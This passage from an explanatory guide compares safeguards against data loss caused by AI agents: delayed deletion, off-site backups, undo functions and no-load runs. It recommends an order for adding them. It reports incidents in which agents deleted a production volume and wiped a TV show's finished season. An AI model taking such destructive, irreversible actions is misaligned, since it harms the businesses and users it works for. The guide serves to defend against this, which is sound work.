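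**Delayed deletion.** Railway already held volumes for 48 hours if someone deleted them on its website, but not if they used the API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a forum thread about a deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee told another customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Eleven days later, PocketOS lost its volume in the same way. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the 48-hour delay now also applied to the API. With that delay, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion without waiting for Railway to find another copy.

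The delay protects the volume but not the data inside it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reports losing a company's bookings and financial records to a single database command. The volume still existed, so there was no deleted volume to restore. Similarly, in the Supabase case, Prisma emptied the database without deleting the storage beneath it.

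Delayed deletion can also confuse people and agents. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes trying to delete a volume several times because it remained in Railway's list, although it was already waiting for removal. An agent could easily make the same mistake, so the reply to a deletion request should give the date of permanent deletion rather than just `true`.

Other services allow more time to undo a deletion. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash folder for a service used to train image-recognition models. Someone can still empty the trash immediately, so an agent that is allowed to delete projects should not also have permission to empty the trash. Deleting a project also cancels any training in progress, and restoring the project might not restart the training.

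Backups cover the widest range of accidents to stored data, including some that nobody foresaw, but only if they survive the accident. PocketOS's regular backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. Railway's separate disaster backups saved the data, though a customer who had read the employee's reply in the earlier case had little reason to count on them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports a more serious loss, in which an agent wiped a finished season from a production server and the show couldn't air.

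Restoring an old copy can also make the database inconsistent with other systems. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old copy, its newest customers no longer had accounts, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the corrections to take weeks. The later recovery presumably made most of that work unnecessary, but a company without a newer copy would have had to do it.

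An undo function can reverse one change without returning the whole database to an earlier state. If the assistant gives 30 products the wrong category, the shop can restore the old categories and keep the orders that arrived in the meantime. For minor, frequent changes, an undo function is usually more worthwhile than a trial.

Of these safeguards, only a no-load run checks what a permitted request would do before it takes effect.

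### In which order to add them

For a business that is starting from nothing, a reasonable order is:

1. Take live credentials away from the agent and give it separate ones for testing. This stops the worst accidents cheaply, and a gate isn't reliable without it.
2. Store backups somewhere the agent and its credentials can't reach, and practise restoring them. A backup may be the only remedy for an accident the other safeguards didn't anticipate.
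3. Turn on delayed deletion wherever the provider offers it, and check that it applies to the API as well as the website.
4. Add undo for frequent changes that are easy to record.
5. Add no-load runs with effect summaries, starting with the irreversible requests that the agent still has permission to make.

Madden describes a planned service, the Prisma Migration Runner, that would combine several of these steps. It would run migrations itself, so the agent would never need the database password. It would first test a migration on a duplicate of the live database, and could make a backup immediately before the real change. Madden promises that users will know "with certainty" whether a migration is safe. That is too strong, because the duplicate won't reproduce the live system's traffic or show whether the migration is what the user wanted.

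The order should change if the agent's main work is irreversible. An assistant that sends invoices and refunds gains little from delayed deletion, and a backup won't bring the money back. Its operator should add the no-load run directly after separating the credentials, before the other safeguards.
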